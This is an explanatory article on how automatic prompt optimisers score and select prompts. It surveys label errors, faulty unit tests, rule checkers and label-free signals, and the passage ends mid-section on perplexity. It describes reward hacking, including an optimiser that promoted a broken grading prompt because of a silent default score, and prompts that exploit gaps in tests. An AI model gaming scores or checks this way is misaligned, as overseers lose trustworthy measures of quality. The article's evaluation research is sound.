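# Reliable signals for evaluating language model outputs when selecting prompts automatically

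## How automatic prompt selection works and why it depends on its score

Automatic prompt optimisation uses software to search for a better prompt, the text of instructions and examples that a language model receives along with each input. The search changes only this text, not the model's weights. People also write prompts by hand, but it is hard to predict how well a wording will work. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested three instructions on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with Google's model PaLM 2-L. "Let's think step by step" gave 71.8% correct answers and "Let's solve the problem together" gave 60.5%. A combination of the two, "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step", gave 49.4%.

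It is hard to tell how well a prompt will work by reading it, so a *prompt optimiser* tests prompts instead. It proposes *candidate prompts*, runs the *task model* (the model that does the work) with each of them on some examples, turns the outputs into a *score*, and keeps the candidate that scores best. The score is usually a number, though some methods use a preference between two outputs instead. Ramnath, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Automatic Prompt Optimization Techniques*, found that accuracy against known answers is the most widely used kind of score. They also list reward models (models trained to rate outputs), statistics of the task model's own output probabilities, comments from a language model, and human feedback.

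A prompt's score can improve even when the prompt gets worse. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an early prototype in which a language model rated code from 1 to 5 on qualities such as readability and robustness. A second model rewrote the grading instructions to bring these ratings closer to reference ratings. The score was the mean absolute error, the average distance between a rating and its reference, so lower was better. One candidate prompt replaced the entire grading rubric with the placeholder "[...Core Rubrics...]". Without the rubric, the first model returned prose that lacked the fields the evaluation program expected. The program caught the parsing errors and silently filled in a 3 for every quality. The original prompt had produced scattered 4s and 5s, and a flat 3 happened to be closer to the human average, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92.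 The optimiser promoted the broken prompt, and the problem was caught only by a human audit.

In an invented example, four pieces of code have reference ratings of 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a prompt leads the model to rate them 3, 4, 4 and 5. These ratings put the code in the right order, but their mean absolute error is 1. Rating every piece 3 would have a lower error, 0.5, even though it wouldn't show which code is better.

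### True quality and the measured score

Write $p$ for a prompt, $x$ for an input from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of inputs that the system will meet in future, and $y$ for the output of the task model $M$ given $p$ and $x$. Let $q(x,y)$ be how good that output is by the standard the user cares about. The *true quality* of the prompt is then an expectation:

$$Q(p)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim M(p,x)}\,[\,q(x,y)\,]$$

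Nobody can compute this. The future inputs have not arrived, and for many tasks $q$ exists only as somebody's judgement. The optimiser computes an average instead:

$$\hat S(p)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s(x_i,y_i)$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the examples in the *selection set* (often called a validation set), and $s$ is a rule that stands in for $q$, such as a match with a known answer or a grade from another model. The optimiser returns the candidate with the highest $\hat S$. Using $s$ for $q$, or $n$ examples for all future inputs, can lead it to choose the wrong prompt.

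A *held-out set* consists of examples that the optimiser never uses to propose or select prompts. It can show whether a prompt scores well only on the examples used to choose it, but it can't show whether $s$ is a poor measure of quality unless someone grades the held-out outputs by a better standard.

In a second paper, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) writes both quantities as expectations, one of the true reward and one of the proxy, and calls their difference the proxy gap. Wahi cautions that the true reward is an idealisation, so in practice expert review or some other imperfect measure has to stand in for it. In Wahi's own code-rating benchmark, for example, senior engineers rated 15 of the 54 directories, and a model tuned to agree with them supplied the reference ratings for the other 39.

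### How GEPA and MIPROv2 choose a prompt

Two optimisers recur in the experiments on this subject. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced the one of that name, short for Genetic-Pareto. It divides the available examples into a part for revising prompts and a selection set. It begins with a single seed prompt, which it scores on the whole selection set, and then repeats the following round until its budget of model runs is spent:

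1. GEPA picks a parent from the pool of prompts it has kept and runs the task model with it on a minibatch, a few examples from the revision part.
2. Another language model reads the parent prompt, the transcripts, the scores and any written comments on the outputs, and writes a revised prompt.
3. The task model runs again on the same minibatch with the revision. If the average score does not rise, GEPA drops the revision.
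4. If the average does rise, GEPA scores the revision on the full selection set and adds it to the pool.

The minibatch has only three examples by default in DSPy, a software library that offers both optimisers, according to its guide *GEPA in depth*. *AdaGEPA* (2026) specifies that a revision must score higher than its parent to pass the test in step 3. With three examples marked right or wrong, getting one more right than its parent is enough.

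In step 1, GEPA chooses the parent using scores on individual examples. For each example in the selection set, it finds the highest score any prompt has reached, and it keeps the prompts that reach this score on at least one example. It then discards any prompt that another prompt matches or beats on every example and beats on at least one. From the rest it draws one at random, with probability proportional to the number of examples on which the prompt has the top score. Suppose the selection set has four examples, and prompt A solves examples 1, 2 and 3, prompt B solves only example 4, and prompt C solves 1 and 2. GEPA discards C because A solves both of those examples and one more. It then picks A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4, even though B has the lowest average of the three. B solves an example that A does not, and a revision of B may keep that ability.

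When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score on the selection set. Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA's rule for choosing which prompt to revise with always revising the current best. On four tasks with the model Qwen3 8B, always revising the best prompt raised the average result by 6.05 points over the seed prompts, while GEPA's rule raised it by 12.44. On their six tasks, GEPA needed between 79 and 737 runs on revision examples to reach its best prompts, out of total budgets of roughly 1,800 to 7,000 runs. Most of the budget went to scoring prompts on the selection set, and those scores were used only to choose among candidates.

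*Batching the Reflective Optimization Loop* (2026) describes a variant of the search that draws several parent prompts at each step, writes several revisions of each, and scores them all at once. The search then adapts to the selection set less often, which should help its prompts generalize to new examples.

MIPROv2 writes its instructions before the search begins. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) introduced its predecessor, MIPRO. According to the DSPy documentation, the current version works in three stages. MIPROv2 first runs the program on training examples and keeps successful runs as worked examples to show the task model. A language model then writes a set of instructions based on a summary of the data, a summary of the program and some of those worked examples. Finally, MIPROv2 searches this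 fixed pool of instructions and worked examples for the best combination. A two-step program with ten instructions and ten sets of worked examples for each step has 10,000 possible combinations.

MIPROv2 uses Bayesian optimisation to search combinations of proposals from a fixed pool. A statistical model, fitted to the scores so far, predicts which combinations will do well, and the next trial tests a promising one. By default, each trial uses a minibatch of 35 examples. Every five trials, MIPROv2 runs the combination with the best average so far on the full selection set, and at the end it returns the one that scored best on that set. The full runs matter because MIPRO draws its minibatches at random, so one combination may outscore another only because it got easier examples. GEPA avoids this problem in its small test by running the parent prompt and its revision on the same examples. Because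 MIPROv2's pool is fixed, past scores cannot improve the proposals themselves, as Opsahl-Ong and colleagues acknowledge.

Two earlier optimisers set the pattern for automatic prompt selection. In APE, introduced in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022), a language model guesses instructions from pairs of inputs and outputs. The program then scores the instructions on subsets of the data, filters out the weak ones and keeps the top scorer. At each step, OPRO, from Yang and colleagues, shows a language model the 20 best instructions so far with their accuracies, in ascending order, and prompts it for eight new ones.

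### Proposing, selecting and reporting

OPRO uses the same accuracy score to guide the writing of new prompts and to choose which of them the model continues to see. GEPA separates these uses more. Its scoring function can return a written comment along with a number, and DSPy passes the comment word for word to the model that revises the prompt. If the function returns only a number, that model sees little more than a caption containing the score. GEPA still uses the number to select prompts.

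A wrong score does more harm than a misleading comment. A misleading comment tends to waste a revision, because the new prompt does no better on the minibatch and GEPA drops it. But GEPA relies on the score to reject bad prompts, so when the score favours the wrong one, nothing later in the search corrects the mistake.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) points out that the score a loop uses to decide what to keep is also the one its logs show as improvement. The paper distinguishes two quantities that such logs do not separate. The *inflation* of a prompt is its score on the selection set minus its score on held-out examples. The *overstatement* of a gain is the gain on the selection set minus the gain on held-out examples, which equals the inflation of the final prompt minus that of the starting prompt. With 16 selection examples, overstatement reached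 26 points in GEPA and 7 in MIPROv2. The optimiser may still have chosen the best candidate when the gain is overstated, but a user deciding whether a longer and costlier prompt is worth deploying would want to know the true gain.

Software defaults can put the same examples to all these uses without the user noticing. If a user gives DSPy's GEPA no separate validation set, it uses the training examples to generate the comments, pick the winning prompt and compute the reported score. Even with separate sets, GEPA and similar methods assume that improvements on the selection data are informative about unseen examples, as *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) states.

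### Chance error, systematic error and error that a search can exploit

Let $S(p)$ be the score that a prompt would get on average over all future inputs, with the scoring rule unchanged. The distance between the measured score and true quality then splits in two:

$$\hat S(p)-Q(p)=\big[\hat S(p)-S(p)\big]+\big[S(p)-Q(p)\big]$$

The term $\hat S(p)-S(p)$ is *chance error*. It arises because the selection set is a sample and because the task model may answer the same question differently on another run. For a single prompt fixed in advance, chance error is about as likely to raise the score as to lower it, and its typical size shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples. For the highest-scoring prompt, the error is more likely to be positive, because prompts whose scores were raised by chance are more likely to be selected.

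The term $S(p)-Q(p)$ is *systematic error*, the part of the error that remains however many examples the optimiser uses. It is sometimes harmless for selection, which needs the right ranking of prompts but not the right scores. In the simplest case, given by Wahi, a proxy equals the true reward plus a constant and therefore ranks outputs exactly as the true reward does. For example, if a lenient grader adds ten points to everything, two prompts that deserve 62 and 58 receive 72 and 68, and the same prompt wins by the same margin. An error that depends only on the input, such as extra leniency on long questions, also cancels, provided that every candidate is tested on the same questions.

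However, a few steps in the optimisers compare a score with a fixed threshold. For instance, GEPA in DSPy by default leaves examples with a perfect score of 1.0 out of the material for revision, so a lenient grader would hide failures from the revising model. A scoring rule can also rank single outputs correctly and still lead the optimiser to the wrong prompt. Suppose prompt A yields two outputs of quality 0.5, and prompt B yields one of 0.1 and one of 0.8. A has the better average, 0.5 against 0.45. Scoring each output by the square of its quality keeps the outputs in the right order but gives A an average of 0.25 and B about 0.33, so the optimiser picks B.

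Systematic errors do damage only when they differ between candidates. For example, a grader that favours long answers will favour prompts that ask for long answers. The search makes this worse because it generates new candidates and keeps those that score well for whatever reason. An error is *exploitable* if the optimiser can reach a prompt that triggers it and scores higher as a result. Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the score in this way while true quality stays the same or falls. Wahi notes that a small change to the prompt can be enough if the exploit lies close to the starting point.

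The silent default of 3 was an error of this kind. It did not affect the score as long as the program could read the ratings, so a check on ordinary prompts could have found nothing wrong. It began to matter when the optimiser produced a prompt whose outputs the program could not read. Adding more examples would only have made the estimate of the false improvement more precise. The improvement would probably have appeared on held-out examples too, since the same program would have filled in 3s there.

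DSPy's GEPA handles such failures more safely. When the scoring function raises an error, GEPA by default gives the example a score of 0.0, the bottom of the usual scale, which penalises prompts that break the output format. This works only if the error reaches the optimiser. If the scoring function catches its own parsing errors and returns a middling grade, as Wahi's prototype did, GEPA does not apply the 0.0.

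## Scores from known answers and programmatic checks

For some tasks, a program can score outputs without relying on anyone's opinion, by comparing them with known correct answers or testing whether they meet explicit requirements.

The simplest rule is exact match. Write $a_i$ for the answer that the program reads from output $y_i$, and $r_i$ for the reference answer, or *label*. Then

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[a_i=r_i]$$

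where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. Ramnath and colleagues list classification and multiple-choice questions as its usual tasks, and it suits any question with one short answer. *The Shared Word* (2026) covers Dutch puzzles in which a single word has to fit three clues. A review of 532 different answers that exact match had marked wrong found only three that deserved credit.

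Accuracy misleads when one class is much more common than the other. Suppose 90 of 100 comments are harmless and 10 are toxic. A prompt that leads the model to call every comment harmless scores 90%. *Balanced accuracy* gives the two classes equal weight:

$$\text{BA}=\tfrac{1}{2}(\text{TPR}+\text{TNR})$$

TPR is the share of toxic comments that the model flags, and TNR is the share of harmless comments that it does not flag. The same prompt now scores 50%, no better than random guessing.

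Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, compared 36 prompts with a starting prompt on CivilComments, a set of online comments. Optimisers wrote 25 of the prompts, and the other 11 changed only how strict the starting prompt was. Thirty-one of the 36 detectably changed accuracy on the weaker of the two classes, but none significantly raised balanced accuracy. The prompts mostly changed how readily the model called a comment toxic. On a selection set of mostly harmless comments, the more lenient prompts would score higher on plain accuracy.

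### Wrong labels

The rate of label errors varies widely between datasets. *KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU* (2026) reports a check of 4,308 English questions in which two language models had to agree on each correction. They corrected 5.1% of the labels overall. The rate was 0.1% in BBH, a set of reasoning problems, and 13.4% in Web Questions, where many answers were vague or outdated.

Reference answers are less reliable for harder questions. Humanity's Last Exam contains 2,500 questions meant to be difficult for the best models. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found wrong or physically impossible reference answers for 16 of 99 physics questions. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) accepted only 668 of the 2,500 questions as released, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Their standard was stricter because ambiguous questions also failed. Eight models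 scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised set, so the original had marked many good answers wrong.

The widest survey, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), used an auditing agent that found major faults in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks. The rate ranged from 13.2% in mathematics to 41.5% in medicine and 42.2% in AI safety and alignment. The faults include unclear instructions, bad grading code and wrong reference answers. These rates are rough because, on three benchmarks with lists of known faults, only 41% to 58% of the agent's findings strictly matched a listed fault, though at least one list was incomplete.

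Random label errors do limited harm to selection. In a two-class task where a fraction $\rho$ of the labels is wrong at random, a prompt with true accuracy $A$ scores

$$A(1-\rho)+(1-A)\rho$$

on average, so the gap between two prompts shrinks by a factor of $1-2\rho$. With 10% wrong labels, a true lead of 5 points becomes 4. The better prompt still leads, but chance error can hide the smaller lead more easily.

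Unfortunately, many label errors follow a pattern, which a prompt can learn. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, traced wrong labels to three sources:

- Mechanical labelling rules, such as a format check that marks a response as the better one because it meets a surface requirement.
- Errors copied from older datasets, such as the mathematics set GSM8K.
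- Questions with no single best answer.

One paper gives an example in which the preferred answer about business etiquette in Japan says that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. The paper attributes this preference label to an automatic judge's bias towards long answers.

Land and Bikel also give a way to find such errors. Stronger models normally match a correct label more often than weaker ones do, so a label is suspect when stronger models match it less often. Land and Bikel ranked questions by this pattern using answers from 114 models, and a panel of strong models judged 95% of the top 200 to have wrong labels. Counting how many of the ten best models disagree with the label did nearly as well, at 91.5%. Someone with a few hundred labelled examples could run a handful of strong models on them and reread the labels that most of the models contradict. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*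 (2026) puts the cost of auditing 50 complex tasks with five models at under $15, though experts still have to review the findings.

Machine-made labels need particular care. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), raters judged fewer than half of the items sampled from one Icelandic question set to be acceptable. Sets that people had written, translated or corrected did clearly better.

### Overlap with a reference text

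Exact match fails when a correct answer can be worded or cut in several ways. For these tasks, the program measures how much of the output overlaps with a reference. If the task is to quote the relevant passage from a document, one common measure is *intersection over union*. With $A$ for the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the answer and $R$ for those in the reference,

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|A\cap R|}{|A\cup R|}$$

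Suppose the reference is a 20-token span, and the model quotes 9 of those tokens and nothing else. These 9 tokens contain the whole answer, and the other 11 are context the annotator happened to include. The intersection is 9 tokens and the union is 20, so IoU is 0.45. If the program requires an IoU of 0.50, it rejects this correct answer.

Scoring the same answer with F1 instead of IoU can turn a fail into a pass. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (here 9/9) and recall (9/20), which is 0.62 and passes the same threshold. For any pair of spans, $\text{F1}=2\,\text{IoU}/(1+\text{IoU})$, so F1 is higher than IoU except when both are 0 or both are 1. An optimiser using the IoU threshold would favour a prompt that asks for longer quotations, since one more token from the reference is enough to pass, though the user may have wanted the short quotation.

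Overlap can also be high when the answer is wrong. If the model copies a 20-token sentence but leaves out the word "not", IoU is 0.95 and the meaning is reversed.

For summaries and translations, Ramnath and colleagues list BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore. BLEU measures how many of the output's short word sequences occur in the reference, and ROUGE usually measures how many of the reference's word sequences occur in the output. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words, so synonyms can match. All three need at least one reference text for every example, which takes more work to write than a class label. They also give lower scores to good summaries that differ from the reference.

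### Unit tests for code

When the output is code, the program can run it. A unit test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and checks the result, and the usual score is 1 if the code passes every test and 0 otherwise. SWE-bench applies this rule to real bug reports from open-source projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two sets of tests. The first set fails before the bug is fixed and should pass afterwards. The second passes before the fix and should still pass afterwards, to show that the change, or *patch*, hasn't broken anything else.

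The developers who fixed the bug wrote these tests, so evaluators don't have to write them, but checking them takes a lot of expert time. To make SWE-bench Verified, three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. It later had at least six engineers examine each of 138 of these that its model o3 did not solve consistently. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems they examined, which is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set.

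Many of the faulty tests are too strict. One imports a function, `get_annotation`, which isn't named in the bug report, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, describe a bug that makes a date widget crash when someone submits a very large year. The test requires the widget to return exactly "0-0-0", but the bug report doesn't specify a return value.

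Aggarwal and Hu had two language models look for such tests, and both flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% in its successor, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* similarly estimates that about 30% of Pro's tasks are broken, for this and other reasons. When Aggarwal and Hu loosened the flagged tests, 61% of 2,186 failing patches passed. Some of those patches may still be wrong, because 29% of failing patches also passed when they loosened tests that neither model had flagged.

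A model can sometimes pass an overly strict test from memory. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 recalled a parameter from a project's release notes. The tests required this parameter, but the task did not mention it. A prompt that helps the model recall old fixes would score well on such tests without helping on new code.

Bad patches also pass when tests cover only part of what the code should do. *UTBoost* (2025) added tests to 26 weakly tested tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and 92 of 584 patches that had passed (15.7%) then failed. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed (about 20%) failed the stronger tests of *SWE-ABS* (2026).

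*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gap. Claude Opus 4.8 passed the tests on 85.0% of the 500 tasks, but it passed the tests and also survived an audit on only 58.2%. The audit searched for inputs on which the model's patch and the original fix behaved differently, and it rejected about 32% of the passing patches. However, a patch can differ from the original fix and still be correct, as the strict tests show. SWE-ABS had the same problem, and its developers had to revise or remove new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests were tied to details of the original fix. The true share of bad patches among those that pass is therefore probably below 32%.

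*SWE-ABS* describes passing the original tests as necessary but not sufficient for a patch to be correct. But many of these tests reject correct patches, so passing them often isn't necessary either. A test that every candidate prompt fails wastes an example but doesn't affect the ranking. The ranking is distorted when prompts differ in ways that the tests score wrongly. For example, a prompt that tells the model to handle unusual inputs may get no credit for it if no test includes such inputs.

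### Rule checks and answer parsing

A program can check some requirements without a reference answer. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with 25 types of instruction that a short program can check. These instructions include word counts, required keywords, a fixed closing phrase, JSON format and a ban on commas. The program needs only the parameters of each instruction, such as "at least" and "400" for a word count, so checking another output takes very little computation.

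Even these rules have borderline cases. If the instruction is to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts the sentence in bold, the formatting marks break a simple text match. Zhou and colleagues therefore score each response in two ways. The strict rule checks it as written. The loose rule is

$$\text{loose}(y)=\max_{t}\ \text{strict}(T_t(y))$$

where the $T_t$ are eight versions of the response: the original, and every combination of removing the formatting marks, the first line and the last line. The response passes if any version does. This rescues the bold postscript, but it also passes a response of 105 words under a limit of 100 if its first line has ten words. GPT-4 followed every instruction in 76.9% of prompts by the strict rule and 79.3% by the loose one.

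The checking code can be wrong. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, found an IFEval prompt that asks for the character "#" at least four times, while the checker could count only the letters a to z. Another prompt asks for the letter "o" at least six times, but its checker required fewer than six. In *CAPITU* (2026), a benchmark in Brazilian Portuguese, a person agreed with the rule checks in 92 of 100 cases. In the other eight, the program rejected a response that the person accepted. Five of these came from a bullet-list checker that required a minimum number of items the prompt never stated.

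Exact match also depends on a rule of this kind, because a program has to find the answer in the output before comparing it with the known answer. Marchenko and Somov limited outputs to 16 tokens, and their program looked first for an explicit label, then for a label word, and then for a bare digit. A prompt that makes the model explain itself first could use up the tokens before the model reaches an answer, so the prompt's score would reflect output format instead of the model's judgement.

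The scoring of unreadable answers can decide which prompt wins. Suppose prompt A gets 80 of 100 questions right, while prompt B gets 76 right and 4 wrong and gives unreadable answers to the other 20. If unreadable answers count as wrong, A wins by 80% to 76%. If the program drops those 20 questions for both prompts, B scores 95% on the rest and almost certainly wins. Marchenko and Somov dropped such questions for all prompts, which suits a study of how well prompts classify. In a product where another program reads the output, an unreadable answer is a failure and should count as wrong. Reporting the share of unreadable answers separately shows whether a prompt fails by giving wrong answers or unreadable ones.

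### Making scarce expert labels go further

Labels are most expensive when only a trained person can supply them. CALICO, a system by Yuan, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *CALICO*, helps researchers label text according to a codebook, a guide that defines each category. In their experiment, two trained coders labelled conversations with AI companions, with 124 to 330 labelled messages for each question that had a single answer. CALICO uses the labels as follows:

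1. It divides them at random into 15% for training, 42% for selection and 43% held out, with similar proportions of each category in every part.
2. The optimiser looks for errors on the training examples and proposes changes to the prompt.
3. The selection examples decide which changes to keep. CALICO undoes a change if the score falls by more than 0.005.
4. It scores the starting prompt and the final prompt on the held-out examples once, after the search has ended.
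5. It checks that the final prompt does not contain any selection or held-out example word for word.

With 124 labels, the split gives about 19 examples for training, 52 for selection and 53 held out. The training part can be small because a few errors are enough to suggest a rule. Each selection example counts for 0.019 of the selection score, so getting one more wrong can undo a change. On the first coder's held-out labels, average accuracy rose from 58.5% with the starting prompt to 73.8% with GEPA and 73.9% with MIPROv2.

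Yuan and colleagues kept the two coders' labels separate and tuned a prompt on each set. The coders agreed on only 34.8% of items when rating how intimate a message was. A prompt tuned on the first coder's labels matched that coder on 75.2% of held-out items and the second on 41.0%. A prompt tuned on the second coder's labels matched that coder on 71.4% and the first on 51.4%. The optimiser had fitted each prompt to one coder's reading of the codebook. If the project needs a shared reading, the coders have to settle their differences before the search, because a high held-out score against one coder doesn't show whether the other would agree.

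### What an average hides

An average score weights each group of inputs by its share of the examples. If 90% of the inputs are in English and 10% in Amharic, a prompt that gains 2 points on English and loses 10 on Amharic gains 0.8 points overall, and the optimiser keeps it.

The average can hide an improvement as well. Marchenko and Somov tested prompts for detecting toxic comments in six languages. One prompt from GEPA raised balanced accuracy on Amharic, initially the weakest language, by 6.1 points, but no prompt achieved a significant gain over the whole test. The Amharic gain was also specific to one task model. Two other models did worse on Amharic with the same prompt than with the starting prompt.

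Scores for separate groups show such changes, but each is calculated from fewer examples. When Marchenko and Somov divided one test set into ten random groups and judged each prompt by its worst group, the number of significant gains fell from 17 to none, although the prompts and their answers were the same. In CALICO, the first coder's average rose by 13.0 points with the system's own optimiser, while accuracy on one of the four questions, the depth of disclosure, fell by 2.3 points. That drop is smaller than the variation between runs, so it may be due to chance.

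### Whether verifiable checks are the most reliable signal

A program is arguably preferable to a judge wherever it can check the output. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1, when asked to verify word counts, tended to estimate instead of counting. The existing verifiers in its comparison had about 10% false acceptances or false rejections. CAPITU's programs also erred in 8% of cases, but their errors clustered in three functions, which a programmer can correct. A deterministic check also gives the same output the same score every time, so it adds no random error.

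But these scores are reliable only for the requirements somebody wrote down. One IFEval prompt asks for a blog post of at least 400 words on how to sleep well. The program counts the words, so 400 words of useless advice pass. Optimising for word count alone does not favour prompts that produce good advice, even if none of them exploits this gap. A later section covers prompts that do.

Stricter checking does not remove the limit. Ma and colleagues replaced tests with formal specifications, mathematical statements of what the code must do, and used software to verify that the code satisfied them for every permitted input. Given a correct specification, Claude Opus 4.8 passed the original tests on about 95% of tasks, up from 85%, partly because the specification showed which functions to change. When the model wrote the specification itself, only 56% of its attempts passed an audit. The most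 common fault, in 42.5% of cases, was leaving out part of what the bug report required. The verifier could then accept code that was correct in the functions the model had described but wrong in others.

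## Signals drawn from the model's own outputs, without labels

Known answers, tests and written requirements take work to produce, and a new task may come with only inputs. Several methods can then score a prompt from the task model's behaviour on those inputs, such as how confident its answers are or how often repeated runs agree. These statistics are indirect measures of quality and help only if the model behaves differently when it is right, for example by giving the same answer more often. A later section on judging covers methods that ask a model to grade its own outputs.

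### Mutual information

Sorensen, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels*, scored prompts by *mutual information*, which measures how much the model's answer depends on the input. The calculation uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the possible answers have probabilities $p_y$, the entropy is $H=-\sum_y p_y\log_2 p_y$. It is 0 bits when one answer is certain and 1 bit when two answers are equally likely. With $X$ for the input and $Y$ for the model's answer,

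$$I(Y;X)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)\approx H\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p(\cdot\mid x_i)\Big)-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}H\big(p(\cdot\mid x_i)\big)$$

The first term is the entropy of the average answer over $N$ inputs, which is high when the model does not favor one answer overall. The second is the average entropy on a single input, which is low when the model is confident on each input.

Sorensen and colleagues compute the probabilities from the model's distribution over the first token of its answer. They add up the probabilities of variants such as "Yes" and "yes", ignore tokens that match no answer, and rescale the rest to sum to 1. Rescaling can hide the fact that a prompt rarely produces a valid answer. If the model puts 1.8% on "yes", 0.2% on "no" and 98% on unrelated words, the rescaled probabilities are 90% for "yes" and 10% for "no". They therefore check a few outputs of each prompt by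 hand first.

Suppose the task is to answer yes or no, and "yes" is right for half of the inputs. Four prompts could then score as follows:

| Prompt | $H(Y)$ | $H(Y\mid X)$ | Mutual information | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: probability 0.9 on "yes" for every input | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 | 50% |
| B: probability 0.9 on the right answer | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 100% |
| C: probability 0.9 on the wrong answer | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0% |
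| D: probability 0.6 on the right answer | 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 100% |

Mutual information correctly puts A at the bottom. But it gives B and C the same score, because reversing every answer doesn't change how much the answers depend on the input. It also puts D far below B, although both get every question right.

Sorensen and colleagues expected the measure to work anyway because of *calibration*. When a calibrated model gives an answer a probability of 60%, the answer is right 60% of the time, so a calibrated model would not behave as the model does under prompt C. They cite evidence that networks are well calibrated after about one pass through their training data but not after many, and they estimate that GPT-3 made an average of 1.57 passes. This argument is about the model in general and can fail for a single prompt, such as one that defines the two labels the wrong way round.

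The experiments tested GPT-3 175B with 20 prompts on each of eight datasets, using 500 inputs per dataset. On average, the prompt with the highest mutual information got 90% of the way from the prompts' mean accuracy to the best prompt's accuracy. For example, if the 20 prompts averaged 60% and the best reached 80%, the selected prompt would reach 78%. The selected prompt was the best of the 20 on three datasets. Mutual information was a less reliable signal with smaller models, especially on two datasets where almost no prompt beat chance.

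Mutual information is also higher when the model's answers are evenly split, even if the correct answers are not. Suppose 90 of 100 comments are harmless and 10 are toxic. A prompt that leads the model to classify every comment correctly and with certainty scores 0.47 bits. A prompt that leads it to call 50 of them toxic, also with certainty, scores 1 bit, though at most 60 of those 100 answers can be right.

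### Entropy measures for ordering examples

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, had already used entropy to choose the order of the worked examples in a prompt. Four examples can be arranged in 24 orders. On a sentiment task, some orders gave more than 85% accuracy and others about 50%. Most of the low-accuracy orders led the model to give one label far too often.

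Their method needs no inputs beyond the worked examples. The model sees the examples in each order and writes new ones in the same style. The method discards the labels that the model made up and uses the texts as unlabelled test inputs. It then ranks the orders by one of two scores:

- *Global entropy* takes the model's top answer to each input and computes the entropy of the resulting shares. It is high when the model uses all the labels about equally.
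- *Local entropy* is the average entropy of the answer probabilities on a single input, the same quantity as $H(Y\mid X)$ above.

Lu and colleagues prefer orders with high local entropy, because a model that is very confident on every input is probably not telling the classes apart. But lower local entropy raises the mutual information score. In the table above, D would rank first by local entropy but only just above A by mutual information.

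Across eleven classification tasks and models from GPT-2 to GPT-3, choosing the order by global entropy improved results by a relative 13% on average, compared with 9.6% for local entropy. With global entropy, the average score over the eleven tasks rose from 57.5 to 67.0 for a GPT-2 model with 0.8 billion parameters, but only from 80.6 to 81.7 for GPT-3 175B, the strongest model, whose results depended less on the order.

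If labels are available, measuring accuracy is simpler. *Order Matters* (2025) tries 128 random orders and keeps the one with the highest accuracy on a labelled development set. But this method needs more than a handful of labels. On a sentiment task, Lu and colleagues held back two of the four worked examples to test the orders. With the largest GPT-2 model, this reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with 66.8% for an average order and 81.8% for global entropy.

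### Agreement among prompts

Liao, Zheng and Yang (2022), in *Zero-Label Prompt Selection*, used the candidate prompts to label the data for one another. The method works as follows:

1. The task model answers every unlabelled input under every candidate prompt.
2. For each prompt, the method adds up the gaps between the probabilities of the best and second-best answers. It sorts the prompts into two groups by this total and drops the less confident group.
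3. The remaining prompts vote on each input, and the winning answer becomes its *pseudo-label*.
4. The method keeps the prompt whose answers match the pseudo-labels most often.

The vote can be a simple majority, an average of the answer probabilities or an average of their logarithms. Averaging logarithms worked best, because it heavily penalizes any answer that even one prompt makes very unlikely. On eleven tasks with T0, an 11-billion-parameter model, the prompts chosen this way had an average accuracy of 63.5%, compared with 63.0% for majority voting and 60.7% for the average candidate.

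One of these tasks was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Five of nine prompts scored 90.9% on a small labelled set, although their test accuracy ranged from 73.3% to 86.3%. Scoring the prompts with pseudo-labels separated them and ranked the best prompt first.

The method depends on the quality of the other candidates. When Liao and colleagues replaced 80% of the prompts with deliberately bad ones, its advantage over the average candidate shrank to 0.5 points. The method also penalises a new prompt for correctly answering a question that most of the others get wrong. This matters more in a search than in a single choice among fixed prompts, because an optimiser that scores by pseudo-labels could reject the improvements it is meant to find.

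### Perplexity of the prompt

*Perplexity* measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For tokens $t_1,\dots,t_K$,

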